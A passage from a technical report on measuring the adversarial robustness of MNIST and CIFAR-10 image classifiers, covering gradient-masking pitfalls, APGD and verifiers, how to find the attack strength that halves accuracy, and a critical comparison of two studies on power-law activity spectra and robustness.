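| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 0.4% |

At a perturbation length of 2.0, PGD with one start overstated accuracy by at least 78 points, and PGD with 10,000 restarts still overstated it by 50. On a cleanly trained network at the same length, PGD with 10,000 restarts was within 3 points of the new attack. Croce and colleagues note that gradient attacks with a Euclidean limit do especially badly on networks trained against per-pixel changes, but they don't explain why.

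The thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their PGD-trained MNIST network may explain this result. The gradient for a blank pixel is zero until the pixel rises past the threshold of about 0.3. An attacker limited to an L2 norm of 2.0 can change four pixels by 1.0 each, well past the threshold, but the zero gradient doesn't direct PGD toward those changes. The result therefore doesn't apply to per-pixel attacks at ε = 0.3, which can't take a blank pixel past the threshold.

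Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, looked for causes in ordinary networks that nobody had designed to resist attack. They identified three:

- **Loss close to zero.** Rounding spoils the gradients of very confident networks, as explained earlier. Their remedy is to compute the loss for the second most likely class and move the image towards that class.
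- **Units that switch.** The gradient takes account only of the units that are on at the current image. In a small CIFAR-10 CNN, one FGSM step at ε = 8/255 switched 8% of the ReLU units and changed which value was largest in 21% of the max-pooling blocks. Their remedy is to use smooth substitutes for ReLU and max-pooling when computing the gradient.
- **Too few steps.** A wide residual network trained with increasing weight decay (a penalty on large weights) kept 7.11% accuracy under five PGD steps, compared with 0.12% for the same architecture without the penalty. Under 100 steps its accuracy fell below 0.1%.

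Addressing the first two causes considerably lowered measured accuracy in cleanly trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 4/255. The small CNNs below have four convolutional layers and two dense ones.

| Network | FGSM | FGSM, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 19.50% | 8.74% | 2.55% | 1.67% |
| Small CNN with batch normalisation | 28.66% | 6.89% | 6.26% | 0.07% |
| Wide residual network | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |

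Adding batch normalisation to the small CNN seems to raise its accuracy by 9 points under plain FGSM, but lowers it by 2 points under the corrected attack.

Width can also make a network look more robust than it is. Lee and Chandrakasan compared a small CNN with one 16 times as wide, using PGD perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 1.0. The wide network appeared 10.14 percentage points more accurate, but the corrected attack reduced the difference to 0.41 points. Wider networks tended to have losses closer to zero, which may also partly explain why Mądry and colleagues found that wider networks trained on clean images withstood FGSM better.

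Lee and Chandrakasan also attacked three of the networks for which Tjeng and colleagues had proved limits, this time with five random starts.

| Network | PGD by Tjeng and colleagues | PGD, 5 starts | PGD, 5 starts, corrected | Proven robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large CNN, ε = 0.3 | 80.30% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 75.81–75.88% |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN, ε = 2/255 | 51.77% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 49.80–50.16% |
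| CIFAR-10, residual network, ε = 8/255 | 23.48% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 22.40–22.71% |

The corrections closed between a third and four fifths of the remaining gap. The main problem was unit switching on MNIST and near-zero loss on CIFAR-10. On another MNIST network, trained for ε = 0.4, the corrected attack gave a robust accuracy of 54.09%, while the exact value was 52.40%, so the three causes don't explain the whole gap.

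### APGD and AutoAttack

Auto-PGD (APGD) deals with two of these weaknesses without needing adjustment for each network. It changes its step size automatically during the attack, and it can replace cross-entropy with a loss called the difference of logits ratio:

−(z_y − largest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the true class's score. Suppose the three highest scores are 30, 10 and 5, with the true class first. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.000000002, too small for an accurate gradient in single precision, but the ratio is −20 ÷ 25 = −0.8. Dividing every score by ten leaves the ratio at −0.8, so large scores alone can't make the attack fail.

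Targeted APGD aims at one wrong class at a time, repeating the attack for several classes. AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, combines versions of APGD with other methods, including Square Attack.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared versions of APGD on large residual networks. On one PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, 100 steps of APGD left 70.28% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and 68.23% with the ratio loss, in about 275 seconds each. The targeted version left 67.29% but took 1,938 seconds. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to the ratio loss, with a few extra steps in between, left 67.44% in the same time as the first two.

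The gain can be larger on small MNIST networks. On some of these, Liu and colleagues found more errors with automatic step sizes than with 100-step PGD, and still more with Square Attack.

### What current verifiers can settle

Verifiers have improved a good deal since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the seven tools that competed that year. A typical task consists of one network, one image and one ε, with a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, and they lose 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

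The winner, α,β-CROWN, encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and propagates the resulting bounds through the network on a GPU. If these bounds are too loose to show whether the image is robust, it splits an unstable unit into "on" and "off" cases and computes tighter bounds for each. For smaller networks, it can also use a mixed-integer program like the one above, but starting with tighter bounds on each unit.

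Some verifiers can now handle tanh networks. α,β-CROWN can also split the input range of a curved function such as tanh, and the lines that bound it fit more closely on each shorter piece. PyRAT, which came third, guarantees a definite answer only for ReLU networks, and only with enough time.

Time still limits exact verification in practice. The competition allows six hours for a set of tasks, or 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. At that rate, 10,000 test images could take up to 25 days on one machine, so it makes sense to attack first and verify only the images on which the attack fails. Another competitor, NNV, has this step built in and searches for errors before it attempts a proof. If any images remain undecided, the result is a range instead of an exact figure, as in the table by Tjeng and colleagues.

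Faster incomplete methods can now handle much larger networks. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, computed bounds for a network with 13.6 million units, though such bounds may be too loose to show whether the network is robust on a given image. The speed also helps verify harder properties of smaller networks, because a verifier can split the box of permitted inputs and check each piece. With 25 seconds per property, their program proved 68 properties on which an established tool ran out of time.

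The two MNIST networks from the start of this report differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. The dense one has 400 hidden units, as many as the dense network that Tjeng and colleagues verified in 3.7 seconds per image. The convolutional one has 58,624, more than their large MNIST CNN. Both would probably take longer than those networks if trained only on clean images, since robust training tends to make more units stable. An experimenter might get an exact figure for the dense network and only a range for the convolutional one.

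## Finding the attack strength that halves accuracy

For a small enough network, a verifier can compute the minimal adversarial distance of each test image. The half-accuracy strength is the median of these distances. Experimenters use it to score networks and to choose an ε for further tests, as in the spectral experiment of the next section. "Half" can mean half of all the images or half of those the network classified correctly before the attack, and these definitions can give very different values of ε.

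### Half of all images or half of the correct ones

As in the earlier linear example, the 50% point, where accuracy falls to 50%, is the median minimal distance over all test images. The half-of-clean point, where accuracy falls to half of clean accuracy, is the median over only the correctly classified images.

| Clean accuracy | Target | Share of the correct images that the attack must break |
|---|---|---|
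| 98% | 50% | 49% |
| 98% | 49% (half of clean) | 50% |
| 62% | 50% | 19% |
| 62% | 31% (half of clean) | 50% |

Whether the target is 50% accuracy or half the clean accuracy hardly matters for a typical MNIST network, but it matters a great deal for a small CIFAR-10 network with 62% clean accuracy. An attack brings that network to 50% by making it misclassify only 12 of every 62 images it had classified correctly. For a network with clean accuracy c above 50%, that share is 1 − 1/(2c). If c is 50% or less, the attack strength at the 50% point is zero. Some of Marro and Lombardi's CIFAR-10 networks, with clean accuracies from 32% to 56%, would therefore have no usable 50% point.

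The 50% point therefore rises with clean accuracy as well as robustness. For example, suppose two hypothetical networks have clean accuracies of 62% and 80%, and the distances for their correctly classified images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.04. Both have a half-of-clean point of 0.020, but their 50% points are 0.008 and 0.015, so the more accurate network looks nearly twice as robust.

The attack strength that halves clean accuracy can also overstate the robustness of a weak network. If the network classifies only the easy images correctly, the measure covers only those images, and they may well need larger perturbations to be misclassified.

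With two classes, the accuracy curve can also go flat exactly at the target. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) gives an example from outside MNIST and CIFAR-10, using classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. It attacked 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that each network had classified correctly. One linear classifier scored 50.0% at ε = 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and 49.9% at 32/255. A flat stretch like this appears when the attack causes misclassification of all the images in one class well before any in the other. Any ε along it halves accuracy, so the half-accuracy strength has no single value.

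### Sweep, bracket, bisect

Finding either point takes a handful of steps.

1. Measure clean accuracy and set the target, either 50% or half of clean accuracy.
2. Run the attack at a coarse series of strengths from 0 up to at most 0.5, where the grey-image argument guarantees that true robust accuracy has collapsed.
3. Find two neighbouring strengths with accuracy above the target at one and below it at the other.
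4. Attack at the midpoint between them, keep the half that still contains the target, and repeat.
5. For each image, record the smallest ε at which any attempt succeeded, and count the image as wrong at every larger ε.

Inkawhich's tutorial has appeared with more than one set of results for its small MNIST CNN, and in a different run from the one tabulated earlier, clean accuracy is 99.12%, so the target is half that, 49.56%. FGSM reduces accuracy to 71.08% at ε = 0.15 and 48.59% at ε = 0.20. Linear interpolation puts the target at ε = 0.198 and 50% accuracy at ε = 0.197. Bisection would measure accuracy at points between 0.15 and 0.20 instead of interpolating. Three halvings would narrow the interval from 0.05 to about 0.006, and five would narrow it to about 0.0016.

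Testing many attack strengths takes little computation with FGSM. The signs of the gradient at the original image don't depend on ε, so the experimenter computes them once per image, then classifies each image once per attack strength. With PGD, the experimenter has to rerun the attack at every ε, because the later gradients depend on where the earlier steps moved the image. The step size should also change with ε. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli set it to ε/4 in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) and ran 50 steps with ten restarts.

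Bisecting only on the images that change from correctly classified to misclassified inside the bracket saves time with PGD. In Inkawhich's run, that would be roughly 2,250 of the 10,000 images. The shortcut assumes that an image the network still classifies correctly at 0.20 would also be classified correctly at 0.175, which is true of a perfect attack but not always of PGD.

Libraries can do the image-by-image search automatically. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes an extension of FGSM that tries ε = s, 2s, 3s and so on, for a fixed step s, until the predicted label changes or ε passes a maximum.

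If the search fails on some images, leaving them out makes the network look less robust than the attack results show, because those images were the hardest to attack. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports mean distances over the correctly classified images on which each attack succeeded, so the means for attacks with different success rates cover different images. A median can include failures as infinite distances, and it stays finite as long as they make up less than half of the images.

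### When accuracy rises again

Bisection assumes that accuracy crosses the target only once, going down, as the attack gets stronger. An FGSM curve can violate this assumption, because a large step may pass over a misclassified point that a smaller step would have reached.

On large networks, accuracy under a one-step attack can stop falling, and even rise, as ε grows. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked a cleanly trained ImageNet network with a one-step method that targets the least likely class. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 27.2% at ε = 4/255, stayed there at 8/255, and rose to 29.5% at 16/255. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports that plain FGSM also succeeds less often at large ε, while attacks with many steps soon reach 100% success. It attributes FGSM's decline to the boundary between classes no longer being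 close to linear over such distances.

After catastrophic overfitting, an FGSM-trained network can be fooled by a small step along the FGSM direction even when the full step doesn't fool it. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli plotted the decision regions of such networks and found a new boundary along that direction. Kim, Lee and Lee, in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, attribute the problem to training only on changes of the maximum size. They instead search along the FGSM direction for the smallest step that changes the network's prediction and train on that.

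A hypothetical example with five images, all classified correctly before the attack, shows what step 5 of the procedure is for. Under FGSM, the network misclassifies image A at strengths of 0.05 and above, B only at 0.10 and 0.15, C only at 0.15 and 0.20, D at 0.25 and above, and E never.

| ε | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at this ε alone | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
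| Accuracy counting earlier successes | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

An experimenter who tested only ε = 0 and ε = 0.30 would measure accuracies of 100% and 60% and conclude that no ε in this range halves accuracy. A change that stays within 0.10 also stays within 0.30, so an image misclassified at one ε can be counted as misclassified at every larger ε. Accuracy counted this way never rises with ε, and it crosses 50% between 0.10 and 0.15. A coarse sweep can still miss attacks that succeed only between two tested strengths.

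Multi-step attacks can fail in the same way when gradients vanish. *Busting the Paper Ballot* compared APGD using the cross-entropy loss with APGD using a loss based on the difference between the two scores. The table lists accuracies for two types of network, trained with or without ambiguous marks among the images.

| Network | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
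| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, without them | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

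In the third row, accuracy rises above 50% between 8/255 and 16/255. A bisection starting from 4/255 and 255/255 would converge on that crossing, although the real half-accuracy strength is below 4/255. Counting earlier successes would prevent this error, but it can't help in the fifth row, where the attack never succeeds. With a different loss, that network's half-accuracy strength is 64/255.

Some curves also never reach the target because FGSM-trained networks can be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, in which FGSM computes its step from the true label and the step is so simple and predictable that the network learns to recognise the label in it. They recommend computing the step from the predicted label instead, as Tramèr and colleagues did. Calibrating with PGD is safer still for a network trained on attacked images.

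### How precise the result is

The test images are a sample, so measured accuracy has a sampling error. If the accuracy is p and there are n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Dividing the error in accuracy by the slope of the robustness curve gives the error in ε. In Inkawhich's run, accuracy falls by 22.5 percentage points between ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.20, or an average of 4.5 points for each 0.01 increase in ε.

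| Images | Standard error of accuracy near 50% | Standard error of ε | 95% interval for ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.005 | ±0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0.001 | ±0.002 |

With 500 images, narrowing the bracket below about 0.005 has little benefit. More halvings would locate the median for those 500 images more exactly but would barely improve the estimate for images in general.

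An experimenter who has recorded each image's smallest successful ε can get a 95% confidence interval for the median from the sorted values, without using the slope of the accuracy curve. The interval runs from about the 228th to the 272nd value for 500 images, and from about the 4,902nd to the 5,098th for 10,000. For the ε that halves clean accuracy, the sample includes only images classified correctly before the attack, so 500 images at 62% clean accuracy give a sample of 310.

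None of this accounts for differences between training runs. The same CNN had a half-of-clean point of 0.214 in the results tabulated earlier and 0.198 here. Both runs used all 10,000 test images, so the choice of images can't explain the gap of 0.016, which is about fifteen times the standard error. The likely cause is different trained weights. If so, a difference of 0.01 between two architectures, each trained once, would mean very little, regardless of the number of test images.

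### Why aim for the middle

Half accuracy is well away from both extremes, where every network either keeps nearly all its clean accuracy or has accuracy near zero.

The curve is also usually steep in the middle, but the standard error of accuracy, which is largest at 50%, partly offsets this advantage. Here are both effects for Inkawhich's run with 500 images.

| Range of ε | Accuracy at start and end | Fall, in points | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of ε |
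|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 99.1% to 96.1% | 3.1 | 0.7 points | 0.011 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 96.1% to 87.4% | 8.6 | 1.2 points | 0.007 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 87.4% to 71.1% | 16.4 | 1.8 points | 0.006 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 71.1% to 48.6% | 22.5 | 2.2 points | 0.005 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 48.6% to 27.2% | 21.4 | 2.2 points | 0.005 |
| 0.25 to 0.30 | 27.2% to 14.1% | 13.1 | 1.8 points | 0.007 |

The midpoint is the most precise target, but 75% and 25% are almost as precise, so precision alone is a weak argument for choosing exactly one half. A curve can also be flat in the middle, as the ballot classifiers show.

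### Scoring networks by median distance

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) scored classifiers by their 50% point in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. They tested a new classifier, ABS (analysis by synthesis), which learns a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. They also tested binary ABS, which first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. They compared both with a nearest-neighbour classifier, a plain CNN, a CNN with rounded pixels, and the PGD-trained CNN of Mądry and colleagues.

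Each image was assigned the smallest change with which any of the attacks made the model misclassify it. This value was zero if the model already misclassified the image and infinite if every attack failed. All six models have clean accuracies of 97% to 99%, so the attack strength that halves clean accuracy would be nearly the same as the one that lowers accuracy to 50%.

| Model | 50% point, all attacks | Accuracy at ε = 0.3, all attacks | 50% point, FGSM only |
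|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | 0.08 | 0% | 0.10 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.19 | 22% | – |
| ABS | 0.23 | 8% | – |
| CNN with rounded pixels | 0.34 | 64% | 0.43 |
| PGD-trained CNN | 0.34 | 88% | 0.45 |
| Binary ABS | 0.44 | 77% | – |

At ε = 0.3 the PGD-trained CNN comes first, while by the 50% point Binary ABS does. Schott and colleagues blame the threshold, because Mądry and colleagues had trained their network for exactly 0.3. At 0.35 Binary ABS would have been far ahead. (A later section returns to rankings that change with ε.)

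The median can also hide large differences in accuracy at a given attack strength. The PGD-trained CNN and the CNN with rounded pixels have the same 50% point, but at 0.3 the PGD-trained CNN is 24 points more accurate. Its accuracy drops sharply just past 0.3, as described earlier, whereas the other network's accuracy declines sooner. The median is therefore a poor guide for someone who expects attacks of at most 0.3.

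FGSM alone overstates the 50% point by a quarter to a third on the three networks where the table allows a comparison. DeepFool with numerically estimated gradients gave the PGD-trained CNN a 50% point of 0.53. By the grey-image argument, the true value cannot exceed 0.5, so the attack failed on many images. Schott and colleagues concede that ABS may have had an unfair advantage, because its structure prevents attackers from computing its gradients in the usual way.

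### Comparing attacks at a strength set for each network

Other experiments compare attacks on fixed networks. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, introduced an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers towards it. To compare it with PGD, they set ε separately for each network so that the best attack would leave roughly 50% accuracy. Their stated reason was that differences between attacks are hard to see when accuracy is near zero or near its clean value.

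The results below are for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,000 images each. Adam-PGD replaces PGD's fixed steps with those of the Adam optimiser.

| Network | ε | PGD | Adam-PGD | Boundary-following attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 0.33 | 60.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| MNIST, certified training | 0.15 | 76.5% | 72.5% | 69.5% |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 0.10 | 32.1% | 31.3% | 31.2% |
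| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 0.03 | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.0% |

These attack strengths only roughly halve accuracy, with the best attack leaving anything from 31.2% to 69.5%. Brendel and colleagues appear to have chosen round values of ε instead of bisecting. This does little harm, because all these accuracies are well away from the floor and ceiling. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, the new attack beats PGD by 11 points. On the CIFAR-10 network, the two differ by a single image in 1,000, and because accuracy there is middling, it is fairly safe to conclude that the attacks are about equally good on that network.

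Accuracies in different rows can't be used to compare the networks, since each network has its own ε. If Brendel and colleagues had reduced every network's accuracy to exactly 50%, the last column would be constant and only the ε column would show how robust the networks are.

### A reference strength borrowed from another network

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, compared training methods at a reference strength, ε_ref, the smallest ε at which FGSM makes a network misclassify 50% of the images. They set ε_ref using networks trained with their own method, which adds a penalty to the training loss that is large when DeepFool can change a correct prediction with a small perturbation. They state this choice of networks in the main text, and those networks' accuracies of exactly 50.00% at ε_ref confirm it, but in the supplement they refer only to "well-trained models".

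Yan and colleagues set a separate ε_ref for each architecture, then attacked differently trained networks of that architecture at the same strength. The last column below shows each network's 50% point divided by ε_ref. The 50% point is estimated by linear interpolation between the measured accuracies.

| Network | Training | Clean | 0.2 ε_ref | 0.5 ε_ref | ε_ref | 50% point ÷ ε_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
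| MNIST, dense | Ordinary | 98.31% | 72.76% | 29.08% | 3.31% | 0.36 |
| | Deep Defense | 98.65% | 95.04% | 88.93% | 50.00% | 1 |
| MNIST, LeNet | Ordinary | 99.02% | 90.95% | 53.88% | 19.75% | 0.56 |
| | Deep Defense | 99.34% | 96.51% | 88.93% | 50.00% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, small CNN | Ordinary | 79.74% | 61.62% | 37.84% | 23.85% | 0.35 |
| | Deep Defense | 81.70% | 72.15% | 59.02% | 50.00% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | Ordinary | 89.64% | 75.61% | 49.22% | 33.56% | 0.49 |
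| | Deep Defense | 89.96% | 80.70% | 70.73% | 50.00% | 1 |

Because ε_ref comes from the more robust network, the ordinary dense network's accuracy at ε_ref is only 3.31%. The ratio of the two networks' 50% points is more informative than the 47-point gap in accuracy, because even a network half as robust as the ordinary one could hardly have scored much lower. Deep Defense multiplied the 50% point by about 2.8 for the dense network, 1.8 for LeNet, 2.9 for the small CIFAR-10 CNN and 2.0 for Network in Network. The mean FGSM distances that Yan and colleagues report rise by nearly the same factors, 2.8, 1.8, 3.0 and 2.0.

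The dense network and LeNet have different ε_ref values, so the difference between their respective results of 3.31% and 19.75% should not be attributed to convolutions.

Calibrating with FGSM probably set ε_ref too high to measure real robustness. For the dense network trained with Deep Defense, the mean FGSM distance was 0.153, relative to the brightest pixel. PGD at ε = 0.1 cut that network's accuracy to 33.18%, so its accuracy must fall to 50% at some ε below 0.1.

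### Matching different kinds of damage

An accuracy target can also be used to compare image changes that have no common unit, such as blur and an adversarial change. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) compared a repeated-FGSM attack with six changes that might occur naturally, including blur, noise, a wave-like distortion and a dot that hides part of the image. They adjusted the strength of each to lower a 152-layer residual network's accuracy by 10 percentage points. The standard deviation of the seven drops was at most 0.26 points on each dataset.

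This target requires a much smaller drop than halving accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 87.86%, it means a fall to about 78% instead of 44%. Gulshad and colleagues wanted a significant drop in accuracy on images people could still recognise.

Gulshad and colleagues then retrained the network on each kind of change and tested it on the others. Training on adversarial images gave no protection against the natural changes and often made accuracy worse. Training on any of the natural changes restored much or all of the accuracy lost to the adversarial attack, and on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy further. But a drop of 10 points leaves only about 10 points to recover, and several kinds of training recovered all of them on some datasets, so the test can't show which of those works best. The adversarial result in particular is weak evidence about stronger attacks, because they tested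 only at the ε that lowered the original network's accuracy by 10 points.

They also repeated the experiment with five attack steps instead of ten, after readjusting ε to restore the 10-point drop. The results barely changed, apart from some differences on a dataset of bird photographs. Fewer steps normally make an attack weaker at a fixed ε, so matching the drop removed most of the effect of the number of steps on the comparison.

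## An experiment calibrated to half accuracy

Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, chose ε so that their attacks would roughly halve accuracy. They were testing an idea from neuroscience that a network withstands small changes to an image better when the variances of its hidden activity follow a pattern found in recordings of the mouse visual cortex.

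### The spectrum of hidden activity

To find a layer's spectrum, an experimenter shows the network many images and records the output of every unit in the layer. The covariance matrix of these outputs has eigenvectors, called principal components, which are directions of activity that are uncorrelated with one another. The eigenvalue λₙ of the nth component is the variance of the activity along it. Sorted from largest to smallest, these variances may follow a power law:

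λₙ ∝ 1/n^α

On logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line with slope −α. A larger α concentrates the activity in fewer components. The table shows the size of this effect for a layer of 2,000 units that follows the power law exactly. The participation ratio, (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ², is a common estimate of how many components matter.

| α | Share of variance in the ten largest components | Participation ratio |
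|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 36% | 41 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 1.4 |

In 2019 Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at photographs, and found α close to 1. They also proved that if the images vary in d independent ways and the number of neurons is unlimited, a smooth code needs variances that fall faster than 1/n^(1 + 2/d). *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) summarises this result.

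A rough calculation gives the same threshold. Later components pick up finer detail, and the nth varies across the images about n^(1/d) times as fast as the first. Its squared slope is therefore about n^(2/d) × n^(−α), and the sum over all n is finite only if α is above 1 + 2/d. In Quanta Magazine's *A Power Law Keeps the Brain's Perceptions Balanced* (2019), Stringer compares a code below the threshold to the coastline of England, where a short step can change the direction completely. In such a code, changing one pixel could change the whole pattern of activity.

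A spectrum that falls much faster is smooth but leaves few dimensions for telling images apart. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that α near 1 balances smoothness against the ability to tell images apart. The threshold is 1.1 for d = 20 and reaches 2 only if d is as low as 2.

The theory doesn't directly predict how a small classifier will behave under attack, so experiments are needed to test whether α affects robustness. A network with finitely many tanh units is smooth whatever its spectrum. The spectrum describes activity on clean images, while an attacker looks for directions in which clean images seldom vary. The spectrum also leaves out the output weights, which determine how much a change in activity affects the output.

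### Two ways to impose a power law

Nassar and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for departing from α = 1. For a layer of N units, they added this to the loss:

(β/N) × the sum over n ≥ 10 of [ (λₙ/γₙ − 1)² + max(0, λₙ/γₙ − 1) ]

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and γₙ is a target that falls as 1/n and equals λ₁₀ at n = 10. A variance 50% above its target adds 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 to the sum, and one 50% below adds 0.25, so the penalty is larger for spectra that fall too slowly. The penalty excludes the first nine variances because the mouse data followed the power law only from about the tenth onwards.

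Gerum and colleagues wanted to vary α, so they used a simpler penalty. They fitted a straight line to log λₙ against log n over a chosen range, took the negative of its slope as α, and added

β |α − α_target|

to the loss. This penalty depends only on the average slope, so a bent spectrum can escape it entirely, while the earlier one constrains every variance from the tenth onwards. Neither limits the overall size of the activity.

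The experiments differ in other ways too.

| | Nassar and colleagues | Gerum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target α | 1 | Many values, from 0.6 to 5 in the shallow network |
| Penalty strength β | 1, 2 and 5, with the best in the main graphs | 0.1 ("weak") and 1.0 ("strong"), both shown |
| Shallow dense network | 2,000 sigmoid units with batch normalisation | 2,000 tanh units |
| Deeper dense network | Three layers of 1,000 units | Three layers of 1,000 tanh units |
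| CNN | 16 and 32 filters, max-pooling, 1,000 dense units | 16 and 32 filters with tanh, then the output layer |
| Images | MNIST | MNIST, and CIFAR-10 for the CNN |
| Training runs per setting | 3 | No repeats reported |
| Attack strength | Whole robustness curves | One ε per network, with others in a supplement |

β = 1 doesn't mean the same thing in the two formulas. Nassar and colleagues' regularised networks also had a small advantage over the ordinary ones, because they chose the best of three regularisation strengths but had only one version of the ordinary networks. Gerum and colleagues say they matched the earlier architectures, but the CNN they describe lacks the pooling and the large dense layer.

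### Results by architecture

Gerum and colleagues attacked the dense networks at ε = 0.05, the CNN on MNIST at 0.1 and the CNN on CIFAR-10 at 0.01. They left out dense networks on CIFAR-10 because the networks' accuracy was too low. They published the accuracies as graphs, so the table gives the pattern and the approximate best α.

| Network | ε | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
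| Shallow dense, MNIST | 0.05 | Best near α = 3, weak penalty | Rises with α | Rises with α |
| Deeper dense, MNIST | 0.05 | Best near α = 2.4, weak penalty | Best near α = 2.1 | Best near α = 2.1 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.1 | No gain over no penalty; lower α generally better | No gain from a strong penalty, no clear peak | Gain from a strong penalty, no clear peak |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | Best below α = 1, weak penalty | Best near α = 3, strong penalty | Best near α = 3, strong penalty |

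The shallow network gives the clearest result. Robustness didn't change when the weak penalty left α at the value the network would have reached anyway, and it rose as the penalty pushed α higher. This control suggests that the weak penalty affects robustness only through α. The strong penalty generally gave more robustness than the weak one. If networks with equal α differ in robustness depending on β, then α doesn't fully explain robustness. Gerum and colleagues plotted both series against measured α, which is the right way to check for this.

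The shallow network's clean accuracy was only 93% to 95%, compared with about 98% for the dense MNIST networks described earlier, probably because training was short. With 60,000 images, batches of 2,500 and 50 epochs, the network got 1,200 updates at a low learning rate. A penalty can change how much such a network has learned by the time training stops, so the effect of α might shrink somewhat with longer training.

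In several places the abstract is more favourable than the results section:

- In the abstract, α around 2 to 3 improves both clean accuracy and robustness in dense networks. In the results, only the weak penalty improved clean accuracy, while the strong one gave the most robustness. With the strong penalty, no α made the shallow network more accurate than it was without a penalty.
- In the abstract, low α gives the CNN on MNIST its best robustness. In the results, neither attack shows a clear peak for this network, and low α goes only with better clean accuracy.
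- For the deeper dense network, the text puts the best α at about 3 and later, for attacks, at about 2. The figure caption gives 2.4 for clean accuracy and 2.1 for attacks.

One sentence in the results also attributes the last row of the table to MNIST, although the figure and its caption show that the images came from CIFAR-10. The abstract and results do agree that, for that network, low α is best for clean accuracy and high α is best for robustness.

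The networks with α near 3 were more robust despite their lower clean accuracy. This makes the last finding stronger, because a network with higher clean accuracy starts with an advantage at any fixed ε.

### Why α = 1 helped in one experiment and higher α in the other

In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (2020), Nassar and colleagues found that their shallow network became much more robust to both attacks when they imposed α = 1. The two papers initially seem compatible, because if an ordinary network has α below 1, raising it to 1 helps and raising it further might help more. A reviewer, whose comments NeurIPS published with the paper, asked what α above 1 would do. Gerum and colleagues published an answer two years later.

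But that reconciliation fails for the shallow network. Nassar and colleagues report that training with the penalty gave this network a much higher effective dimension than the ordinary one, measured as the number of components that account for 90% of the variance. Their network became more robust as its activity spread over more dimensions, while Gerum and colleagues' network became more robust as its activity concentrated in fewer.

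Sigmoid units with batch normalisation may respond differently from tanh units without it. The effective dimension also depends heavily on the first nine components, which the penalty of Nassar and colleagues does not constrain, so the tail could have become steeper while the total spread increased. Both penalties may also improve robustness through a mechanism largely unrelated to α, such as discouraging large weights. Training the same network with both penalties, at α = 1 and α = 3, would distinguish between these explanations.

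The deeper networks of Nassar and colleagues show that it matters which layers receive the penalty:

| What they changed | Deeper dense network | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the last hidden layer only | No effect on robustness | More robust |
| Penalty on all hidden layers | More robust | About the same as the last layer only |
| Second layer forced to a flat spectrum (α = 0) | Less robust | – |
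| The same, with the penalty on the last layer | Still less robust | – |

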